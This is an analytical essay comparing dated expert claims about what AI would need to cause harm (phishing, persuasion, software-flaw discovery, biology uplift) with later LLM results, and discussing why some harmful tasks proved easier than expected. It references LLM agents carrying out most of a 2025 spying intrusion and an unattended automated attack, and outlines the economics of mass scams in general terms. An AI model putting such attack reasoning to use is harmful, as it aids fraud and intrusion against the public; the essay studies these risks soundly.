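The details of the laboratory trial do not fully support the idea that participants failed because they lacked hands-on skill. Growing cells was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, because people have to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. More than 80% of both groups failed to assemble DNA, a task that starts with choices people make at a computer.

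In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the LLM group's conversations and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong with that task. They looked at whether participants had chosen the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them.

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, according to their notebooks, and four others used the wrong method. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis implied a rate about half as high, 12 of 56, or 21%, which made it look as if most had failed at the bench. It had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces that happened to include the right ones.

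Many of the LLM group's failures on this task began with a bad plan, and the models had often given incorrect advice. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and the same 41% had succeeded, about 25 members of the LLM group (32%) would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Better advice on this task also would not have directly helped with producing the virus, a task that 82% of the LLM group did not complete.

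Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their analysis explains part of the failure, but hands-on skill clearly mattered too, since most people with a workable plan still did not succeed. Better written advice will not give a beginner that skill, but a better model can stop giving wrong advice about which materials to use.

### Evidence from newer models

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back, and these models handle poorly written questions better. Both changes should help beginners most, because they are the least able to notice a mistake or word a question well. This evidence of greater uplift is indirect, because the new analysis involved no further laboratory work.

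People with more training may gain more from AI. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of 33 biologists with doctorate-level training. Those who used AI averaged 64% of the available marks, while those with only the internet averaged 37%. The test assessed only written plans, and even the best did not look fully workable to the assessors.

In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that the models still have shortcomings. The benchmark is closer to what the beginners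 faced in 2025, but even if an AI agent interprets results well, someone else still has to handle the samples.

AI can give laboratory advice in forms other than text. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a system called LabOS. After one week of training with it, junior scientists performed a procedure on cells with results almost indistinguishable from those of experts. If such guidance works more widely, it could shorten the practice that the tacit-knowledge argument depends on. The evidence so far is limited because the users were already scientists, the report describes a single procedure, and the professor who said the results looked identical works on the system.

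Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the results of repeating the laboratory trial with newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence that correctable mistakes by the models had caused many of the failures. The 27% forecast for 2025 was too high, but if that evidence is right, 11% may be too low for 2030.

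In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. Such studies are hard to keep up to date. METR reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that AI companies released four new leading models while it ran. The researcher whose comments METR published proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check what quicker benchmarks seem to show.

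## Comparing the cases: how general the systems were and how far the claims failed

The table below lists 12 dated claims from the earlier cases, each with the most directly relevant result. The letters mark the strength of each claim: (a) the task requires general intelligence, (b) it requires some substitute for general intelligence, and (c) the result is far off or unlikely soon.

| Date | Claim | Strength | Later result | System | Human share | Test or real harm |
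|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Hofstadter: a program that can beat anyone at chess will be generally intelligent | a | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | Narrow | Engineers built it for chess | Real match, no harm |
| 2002 | Kapor: a computer without human experience cannot fool a determined judge | b | Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a person in 73% of short games in 2025; the bet is still open | LLM | Researchers told it what sort of person to play | Test |
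| 2003 | Von Ahn and colleagues: a program that passes the puzzles guarding new accounts can solve a hard AI problem | b | A program read distorted text 99% of the time in 2014; spammers had already hired people | Narrow | None for the program; people solved the spammers' puzzles | Test (program), real abuse (spammers) |
| 2015, 2024 | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley: AI does not remove the need for unwritten laboratory skill | b | 5% of beginners with LLMs and 7% without finished the core tasks in 2025 | LLM as adviser | All the laboratory work | Test |
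| 2019 | Anonymous commenter: the flaws that conventional tools miss will take "genuine AI" | a | Automated systems found at least 20 of 29 planted flaws that a fuzzer missed in 2025 | LLMs with conventional tools | Teams spent two years building the systems | Test |
| 2021 | Slonim and colleagues: a single network that can debate is implausible | b | One LLM won 51% of written debates with experienced debaters in 2026 | LLM | None during the debates | Test |
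| 2021 | Rapid7: transformers will not suffice to find subtle flaws | b | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in 2026 | LLM with tools | An initial request, then checks | Real software, for defence |
| 2023 | IBM: people understand emotions in ways AI does not | b | AI's phishing emails matched experts' in a small 2024 study | LLMs in custom software | People built the software | Test |
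| January 2024 | NCSC: moving through a network will rely on human expertise in the near term | c | Claude did most of the tactical work in a 2025 spying campaign | LLM agent | Chose targets, approved main steps | Real harm |
| May 2025 | NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 | c | Google reported an attack with nobody in the loop in November 2026 | Several LLMs | Built and started the system | Real harm |
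| July 2025 | Median forecaster: no LLM will match a top team of virologists until after 2030 | c | OpenAI's o3 had matched one by April 2025 | LLM | Virologists wrote the questions | Test |
| 2025 | Halstead: breaking into the most secure systems is very close to AGI | a | None yet | – | – | – |

Five of the 12 claims were clearly wrong: Hofstadter's on chess, Slonim and colleagues' on a single network, Rapid7's on transformers, the virology forecast and the NCSC's forecast of January 2024. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim has held up so far, although bad advice from the models explains some of the beginners' failures. Von Ahn and colleagues were right about programs but overlooked hired workers. The remaining five are untested, are too vague to score, or depend on how a word such as "advanced" or "genuine" is defined.

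Narrow systems solved only chess and distorted text. Nine of the other ten claims have a result, and every one of those results involved LLMs, the most general AI systems anyone has built. The best defence of the claims is that the harms may have required generality after all, and appeared within about three years of each other once AI was general enough.

Narrow systems had done easier versions of some of these tasks. One sent the phishing messages of 2016, and fuzzers had long found the easier software flaws. But LLMs were the first systems that could hold a conversation that withstands questioning, persuade people better than an expert can, and carry out intrusions that need a new decision at every step. Whether that supports the claims depends on how general LLMs are, and in 2026 people who have studied the question still give three incompatible answers.

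### LLMs are narrow, and the claims failed

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known sceptic about LLMs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to develop an alternative. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build "world models", systems that predict how their surroundings will change if they take a given action. He therefore has a financial stake in whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence, as do the people who sell them.

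One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of text on the internet with the amount of data a child takes in through sight. Yang's *Yann LeCun: AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 trillion and 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through sight alone. LeCun concludes that nobody will get human-level AI by training on text alone.

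Counting bytes is a crude way to compare the two, because most of what a child sees each second repeats the second before. But even if LeCun is right, the missing knowledge is about the physical world, and few of the harms in the table need it. He said in Seoul in October that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to *AI "godfather" Yann LeCun: next-generation AI must understand the real world* (ifeng, 2026, also in Chinese). Phishing emails, political arguments and code for breaking into computers are also made of words and symbols. Biology depends most on handling physical objects, and the beginners mostly failed at it. LeCun's view fits this record well and implies that the other harms never required human-level intelligence.

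*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible, because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If so, a harm that required AGI could never happen, so a single automated example would refute a claim of strength (a).

Other sceptics object to the evidence for general intelligence. Marcus and two colleagues argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, differ from the real-world flexibility that AGI has historically meant. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more basic objection in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, arguing that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible message, could pass any test taken through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent.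 Maudlin infers that how a system produces its answers matters, as well as the answers themselves. This is a reasonable point about intelligence, but a fraud victim loses the same amount of money whether the system looked up its replies or reasoned its way to them.

Recent results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark cast doubt on LeCun's claim at Brown that almost no AI agent could predict the outcome of its own actions. In this benchmark, an agent enters unfamiliar simulated environments and has to work out their rules and goals without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median human baseline. It is hard to see how a system could use so few actions without predicting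 anything. However, these environments are simulated, and ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Anyone who agrees with the sceptics that LLMs lack general intelligence cannot consistently defend the claims, because LLMs have already done things that, according to the claims, required general intelligence.

### LLMs are partly general, and the claims set the bar too high

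In 2023, the DeepMind researchers who proposed the "Levels of AGI" framework rated LLMs as "Emerging AGI". *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that no deployed system had reached the next level, "Competent AGI", at the time. An emerging system is as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of tasks, while a competent one at least matches the median skilled adult. The models of late 2026 would probably earn a higher rating.

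Bubeck and colleagues gave a more generous description that year. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts their argument, in a paper on "sparks" of AGI, that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence because it could solve new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Critics cited Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, arguing that enough training data can produce the skill without any general ability to reason.

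If generality comes in degrees, each harm has its own threshold, and the scores from *A Definition of AGI* roughly indicate some of these thresholds. GPT-4 scored 27%, but it persuaded more people in online debates than ordinary human opponents did. The emails that matched those of phishing experts came mainly from models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 scored 57%. These scores are averages across abilities, so they don't mean that persuasion requires 27% of human abilities, but they suggest that it requires far fewer than all of them.

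This answer fits the LLM results better than the sceptics' does. The systems were too broad to compare with Deep Blue, and their breadth was useful, but they did the harmful tasks while still falling far short of people in other respects. On this view, a claim of strength (a) was right that generality matters but greatly overstated how much was needed.

### LLMs are general intelligence, and only the date was wrong

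In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, four academics argue that AGI already exists (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They use a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that people still recognise clear cases and infer general intelligence in one another from behaviour and conversation alone.

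Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people manage. Chen and colleagues judge that leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than anyone asks of an individual human. They also deny that general intelligence must be perfect, work like a human brain, or have a body.

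Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous found these replies too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition concerns tasks humans can do, so it is odd to call a critic biased for counting tasks that involve moving and handling things. Will Conner thought a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals when its situation changes, and wanted more argument for the claim that it need not. LeCun rejects the premise that people are the standard example of general intelligence. In an October 2024 talk, reported in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024), he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that he hates the term AGI.

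Others agree that AGI has arrived but disagree about when. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, announced its arrival in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the reasoning is that how general a system is differs from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were barely articulate but general, because predicting the next word takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that has mastered it can go on to do many others.

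Two executives dated the arrival of AGI to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that AGI has arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, and the society notes that no generally accepted test exists. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores owe much to heavily optimised prompts. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. He meant this as a criticism, but speed alone gave AI much of its lead in the 2016 phishing contest and the 2026 persuasion experiments.

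These dates matter because if a result requires AGI, AGI has to come first. If AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra, most of the results in the table came before it, including the spying campaign of 2025 and the thousands of flaws Mythos Preview found, so the claims were wrong. Chen and colleagues assessed the models of early 2026 but didn't say when models first became general, so their argument leaves open whether the models of 2024 and 2025 were general too.

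Agüera y Arcas's date is early enough to cover all the LLM results, but it makes the requirement very easy to meet. By this standard GPT-2 was presumably general too, and in Slonim and colleagues' ratings a version of it lost to Project Debater, a system built for one purpose. A reader who saves the claims this way has to accept that the required intelligence was available years before anyone saw most of the harms, so defenders could not have taken comfort in a long wait for AGI.

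### How many claims the definition decides

For most cases in the table, it does not matter which of the three answers is right. Rapid7 wrote that transformers would not suffice, and they did, whether or not a transformer can be generally intelligent. The choice of answer also makes no difference to Slonim and colleagues' doubts about a single network or to forecasts that only gave a date. Kapor's bet is settled by its own rules, and the beginners in the laboratory trial failed whether or not the AI advising them counts as an AGI.

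The definition of AGI can affect only the three claims of strength (a). The chess claim failed under any definition, because nobody considers the machine that mastered chess general. Halstead's claim about the most secure systems has no result yet. Only the third claim, an anonymous comment on a security blog, currently depends on the definition. The dispute over whether AGI has arrived can therefore hardly change the overall record of these predictions, because so few of them depend on it.

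Software far narrower than any LLM has also shown a harmful ability. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model could propose highly toxic molecules, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) cites this result as an example of the dual use of predictive models. However, the researchers did not make any of the molecules. Someone would still have to produce the substance, confirm that the prediction was right, and turn it into a weapon.

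### The AI effect

The AI effect can distort how we judge these claims in hindsight, because people tend to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Reading printed text, for example, was once a central problem in AI and is now a feature of office scanners. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with defining AI as whatever machines have not done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern in *Machines Who Think*, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as mere computation as soon as they understand it.

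Once a program can do a task, people tend to conclude that the task never needed intelligence. This habit makes old claims about what a task requires look sillier than they were. It also makes the claims impossible to confirm, because each success is taken as evidence that the task was easy rather than that the machine had the intelligence the task required.

Changing one's mind about what a task requires can still be reasonable. Hofstadter learned something about chess from Deep Blue, namely that searching millions of positions was enough to win. Chen and colleagues criticise a different pattern, in which people revise a hypothesis after each new success so that it always predicts failure just beyond what machines can do. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the person named the missing ability beforehand and kept to it.

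By that test LeCun does fairly well. In October 2024 he pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours while no car can yet drive itself everywhere, and he made the same point in Seoul two years later. His position on reasoning has changed more. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* reports that he once listed reasoning, planning and lasting memory among the things LLMs lack. By October 2026 he was describing mathematics as a task of predictable sequences, though most people didn't describe it that way when machines were bad at it.

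Companies now have a reason to make the opposite mistake and declare AGI too early. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies are trying to erase it. An early declaration would make the old claims that AI harms require general intelligence look more accurate than they were, because any harm the company's models then caused would seem to have come after AGI.

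### Whether the sample is fair

The share of the 12 claims that failed is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because the claims are not a random sample. They cover five kinds of harm and one game, and most were included because a later result made them interesting.

Some famous dismissals of AI risk do not belong in the table. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun has said that someone should build a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worries about controlling superintelligent AI. According to Digital Watch, he was dismissing the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Neither man was talking about phishing or stolen passwords, so an AI system that steals passwords does not refute them. LeCun even told his audience at Brown that agents that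 act without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. Any reassurance about AI in general that listeners took from such remarks would have been their own inference.

The sample also overrepresents failed claims, because people remember them better. When a machine does something an expert had called impossible, people quote the expert for years. They have little reason to repeat a cautious forecast that came true, and a claim that a harm is far off attracts no attention as long as the harm hasn't happened.

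The same process can produce a collection that suggests the opposite. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open. Its early entries are nearly all too optimistic about AI. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do, and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. Someone who read only that list would conclude that AI always disappoints. The archive's categories are AGI, superintelligence, the singularity, and jobs and society, with none for fraud or hacking.

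A complete record is less dramatic than either collection. The State of AI Report, an annual review from an investment firm, publishes predictions each year and grades all of them a year later. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Nobody has kept a comparable record of claims about what AI would need to cause harm.

Many people expected these harms to arrive before general intelligence. In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and warned that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required human labour and expertise. Spear phishing was one of their main examples, and they cited the 2016 Twitter experiment as evidence. The five years ended a few months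 after ChatGPT's release and before most of the LLM results in the table, so if anything they expected the harms slightly too soon. Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast about persuasion followed similar reasoning.

People may also have underestimated AI in general, rather than making a particular mistake about harms. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

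Todd, who writes about AI and careers, included his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Compared with these errors, predicting a virology result five years too late looks ordinary. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so his conclusion suits his earlier position, but anyone can check the numbers and dates in the forecasts.

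In a smaller comparison, hacking appeared harder to foresee than other skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked predictions for the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, the largest error of the five. That error comes from one benchmark in one year, so it could easily be an accident.

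Forecasts about consequences have gone differently. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. In the biology trial, the median forecast of how many beginners would succeed with an LLM's help was about five times too high.

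## Why some harmful tasks needed less than expected

Phishing, persuasion and the search for software flaws needed less AI capability than many people had expected, while laboratory work needed more. A good explanation has to account for both errors. The usual explanation is decomposition, meaning that people imagined one mind doing a whole task, and then engineers or criminals divided it into easier parts. This is true of some cases, but people often use the word for two different ideas.

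### Splitting a task and skipping part of it

Splitting a task means sharing its steps among several workers, programs or tools. Together they must still supply every ability the task needs, but no single one needs all of them. Spammers did this when they paid people to read CAPTCHAs for their bots.

A harm can also succeed without some of the abilities a skilled person would bring to it, just as Deep Blue won chess games without being able to say what checkmate was. Ashley Madison's software could not hold a conversation, and nobody held one on its behalf. The ability was unnecessary because members had to pay before they could reply.

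If people split a harmful task up, the claim that it required general intelligence may have been right about the abilities involved and wrong only in assuming that one machine would need them all. But if the task was done without one of those abilities, the claim was wrong about what the task required.

Splitting a task does not lower the standard for success. IBM's engineers divided debating among four modules, but Project Debater still had to convince an audience, and expert humans gave better speeches. The laboratory trial also consisted of separate tasks, yet hardly any beginners completed the core tasks.

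### Many attempts or many steps

Suppose each attempt at something has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

A system that gets most steps right will still usually fail at a long task if every step must succeed. With ten steps at 90% each, the chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% each, it is about 11%. But if a task allows many attempts and only one has to work, even a system that fails nearly every time can be almost certain to succeed eventually.

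Mass fraud is like the example of 300 attempts, because each message goes to a different person and the swindler needs only a few of them to pay. In laboratory work, as in the ten-step example, one mistake can ruin everything that follows.

Small gains in reliability at each step also compound over a long sequence. In a ten-step task, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 90%. This may partly explain why one OpenAI model never got through AISI's hardened network and a later one succeeded in every completed run.

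### Why real attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts at the same problem all face the same difficulty. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success against one target in ten and no chance against the others. The average chance per attempt is 1%, but 300 attempts against one randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, because nine targets in ten never yield to any attempt.

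The usual formula for an AI system's chance of solving a problem at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, where *s* is the average chance of success per attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this formula gives only an upper limit when some problems are harder than others. The real chance then tends to rise along a power law, much more slowly than the formula implies. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already reported curves of this general type for most of the tasks and models it examined.

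The effect can be strong. In data from METR, when an AI system tried the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian made this comparison, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports it.

A swindler avoids most of this problem by writing to 300 different people instead of to one person 300 times. But the problem can return if all the messages face the same obstacle. If a spam filter has a 50% chance of recognising the message, and blocks every copy when it does, the chance of at least one success falls from 95% to about 48%.

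The same kind of correlation makes people more likely to complete a sequence of steps. If nine people in ten can do all ten steps and the other person can do none, the average success rate at each step is 90%, and 90% of people finish, compared with 35% if success at each step were independent. Something similar happened in the laboratory trial, where the same few people tended to succeed at several tasks.

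It is harder to say how the risk of failure changes during a long task. METR rates AI systems by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the systems complete half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a system might face the same risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

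Ord withdrew the suggestion in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the risk of failure falls as a task continues, which would make success on very long tasks more likely than simple multiplication implies.

Zhao then showed that data of this kind cannot settle the question. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and as tasks get longer, easy ones make up a growing share of the successes. The average risk can therefore appear to fall even when the risk within each task is constant. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models did shorter and longer versions of an artificial task. Doubling the number of steps lowered the models' accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared. Much of this effect came from the longer lists the models had to consult. A 90% success rate on a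 short exercise may therefore not hold when the same step is part of a longer task, although nobody has run this test on laboratory work or cyberattacks.

### Cheap failures, and victims who select themselves

A method that succeeds once in 300 attempts is useful only to someone who can tolerate 299 failures. An email costs almost nothing to send, but Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that each reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. Most people who reply eventually see through the story, and the time spent on them is wasted.

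Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, expressed this as a formula. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing somebody who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If 1% of people would pay, the gain from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

When potential victims are rarer than that, a swindler has to choose whom to pursue, and many potential victims escape. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the swindler can guess fairly well who will pay. If one person in ten would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of those people. If only one in 100 would, it reaches 34% of them. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts actual victims by a factor of about 24.

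Herley uses this to explain why many scam emails are absurd. On one website that collects them, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although the story was already notorious. The absurdity drives away people who would have replied and then backed out, so the few who do answer are unusually likely to pay. The scam therefore doesn't require the ability to deceive a careful reader, which one might have thought essential.

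Herley's argument is a mathematical model with some supporting observations, and he did not test plausible emails against implausible ones on real recipients. A blog post that borrows his title, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, quotes research that describes the victims as mainly well-educated professionals, such as professors, doctors and lawyers. That description fits badly with Herley's view that the emails pick out the most gullible people, although educated people can still select themselves by replying. Self-selection cannot explain why tailored phishing emails succeed, because they are designed to be believable.

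LLMs could make self-selection less important by making conversation cheaper. If the gain rose from 99 to 9,900 times the cost of a failure, Herley's threshold would fall from 1% of people to about 0.01%, and swindlers would have less reason to put off sceptics. But trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models in the scam compounds. Cheaper conversation would also weaken Herley's proposed defence of wasting swindlers' time with false prospects, because that works best when a person has to spend the time.

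Outside bulk fraud and fake accounts, failure tends to bring greater losses. A failed intrusion can alert the defenders, and a failed experiment uses up days and materials. In the persuasion studies, researchers had to pay people to listen at all. Low losses from failure are therefore a good explanation for a minority of the cases.

### Knowing which attempt worked

Making many attempts helps only if someone can identify the successful one. Bay and Yearick separate coverage, which is whether any of a model's answers is right, from selection, which is picking the right one. Coverage keeps growing with more attempts, but selection soon stops improving because a common method is to take the most frequent answer, which is wrong on some problems. With a reliable automatic checker, selection matches coverage, but few fields have one. Exceptions include programming, which has test suites, and mathematics,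 which has software that checks proofs.

The search for software flaws fits this explanation well, since running a program can show whether a suspected flaw is real. A website also accepts or rejects a CAPTCHA answer immediately. A scammer doesn't even have to choose the best messages beforehand, because they can send them all and see from the payments which ones worked. By contrast, a beginner in a laboratory has to follow one piece of advice and may wait days to learn that it was bad.

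Checking also raises the chance of completing a task with many steps. If each of ten steps works 80% of the time, the chance of finishing all ten is 11%. If a person notices every failure and can repeat the step once, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to 66%. Someone who can't recognise a failure gains nothing from being able to repeat the step. METR's researchers saw a related weakness in early 2025, when AI agents still struggled in "messier" environments that gave no clear feedback.

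Persuasion is the main evidence against this explanation. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay on what makes tasks hard for AI, suggests that legal reasoning may be difficult because nobody can give a model instant, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. Nobody can do this for political arguments either, yet general-purpose models out-persuaded champion debaters, so although such feedback helps, some harmful tasks did not require it.

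### Help from people, tools and written records

Much of what the early systems lacked came from people, such as the hired CAPTCHA solvers, and from existing tools, such as the ready-made hacking tools of the 2025 spying campaign. This helps explain how a harm could happen before AI could do all of the work, but not how AI came to do so much of it. It also explains less each year. Nobody helped the models that crossed AISI's hardened network or won over voters in the 2026 experiments.

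Human help can also fail to make up for what an AI system cannot do. In the laboratory trial, people did all the physical work but lacked the skill for it, and advice from a capable AI system did not make them skilled.

A bigger reason is that the internet contains vast amounts of code, argument and ordinary conversation, and models trained to predict this text learned to produce more of it. The lack of special datasets of bugs or debates therefore mattered little.

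But the number of records does not always determine how well a model performs or how much it helps its users. On the virology test, o3 did well although the answers were hard to find online, and Deep Blue won at chess mainly by searching through moves. Published methods for assembling DNA are plentiful, yet the models gave beginners bad advice about it. Records seem to matter most when the task is to produce text or code, because the model can then learn from finished examples of the work as well as descriptions of it.

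### How experts judge difficulty

Experts often describe what a task requires by describing how people do it, as Kapor, IBM and Rapid7 did. These descriptions establish what a machine would need only if we assume that it has to work the same way.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether machines can do it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with drawing a box around every cat in a photograph. Most people can do only the second task without help. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

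Experiments suggest that people use themselves as a guide to what AI will do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, which distorts their expectations of its performance. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), volunteers predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decisions and, on average, overestimated how similar they would be to human choices.

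*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This expectation could produce both errors in the record. People may conclude that a chatbot that fails at common sense could not run a fraud, or that one that beats virologists on a test could guide a beginner through an experiment.

One result points the other way. If people judge AI by human standards, a mistake on an easy task should damage their trust more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested this with 577 people who used AI to make diagrams. They used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use of the AI rather than beliefs about its abilities,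 so those beliefs may still have been mistaken. None of these studies tested specialists judging a harmful task, so they are indirect evidence about the claims in the record.

Experts can also make a task sound too easy, as the virologists did when they forecast the results of the laboratory trial. Psychologists have repeatedly found that experts misjudge what novices know and how long they will need, and that warning people about this kind of bias does little to remove it. Specialists who assume a task must be done their way can therefore overestimate what a machine needs and overlook what a human beginner lacks.

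### Drexler's services and the single model

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (January 2019), the researcher Eric Drexler gave the fullest early version of the decomposition view. He argued that general intelligence did not have to exist in one machine, because a growing collection of AI services, each focused on its own task, could eventually cover everything people do, including developing new services. If so, a harm that requires many different abilities could happen before any single machine has them all.

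Drexler wrote mainly about the safety of very advanced AI and only briefly about crime. He warned that advanced AI services could "further empower bad actors" but said they could also help to detect them. His account contains a useful criticism of requirement claims. People who start by imagining one all-capable machine ask how it might be divided, but engineers usually build systems by combining parts. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, would combine separate components for vision, planning and speech.

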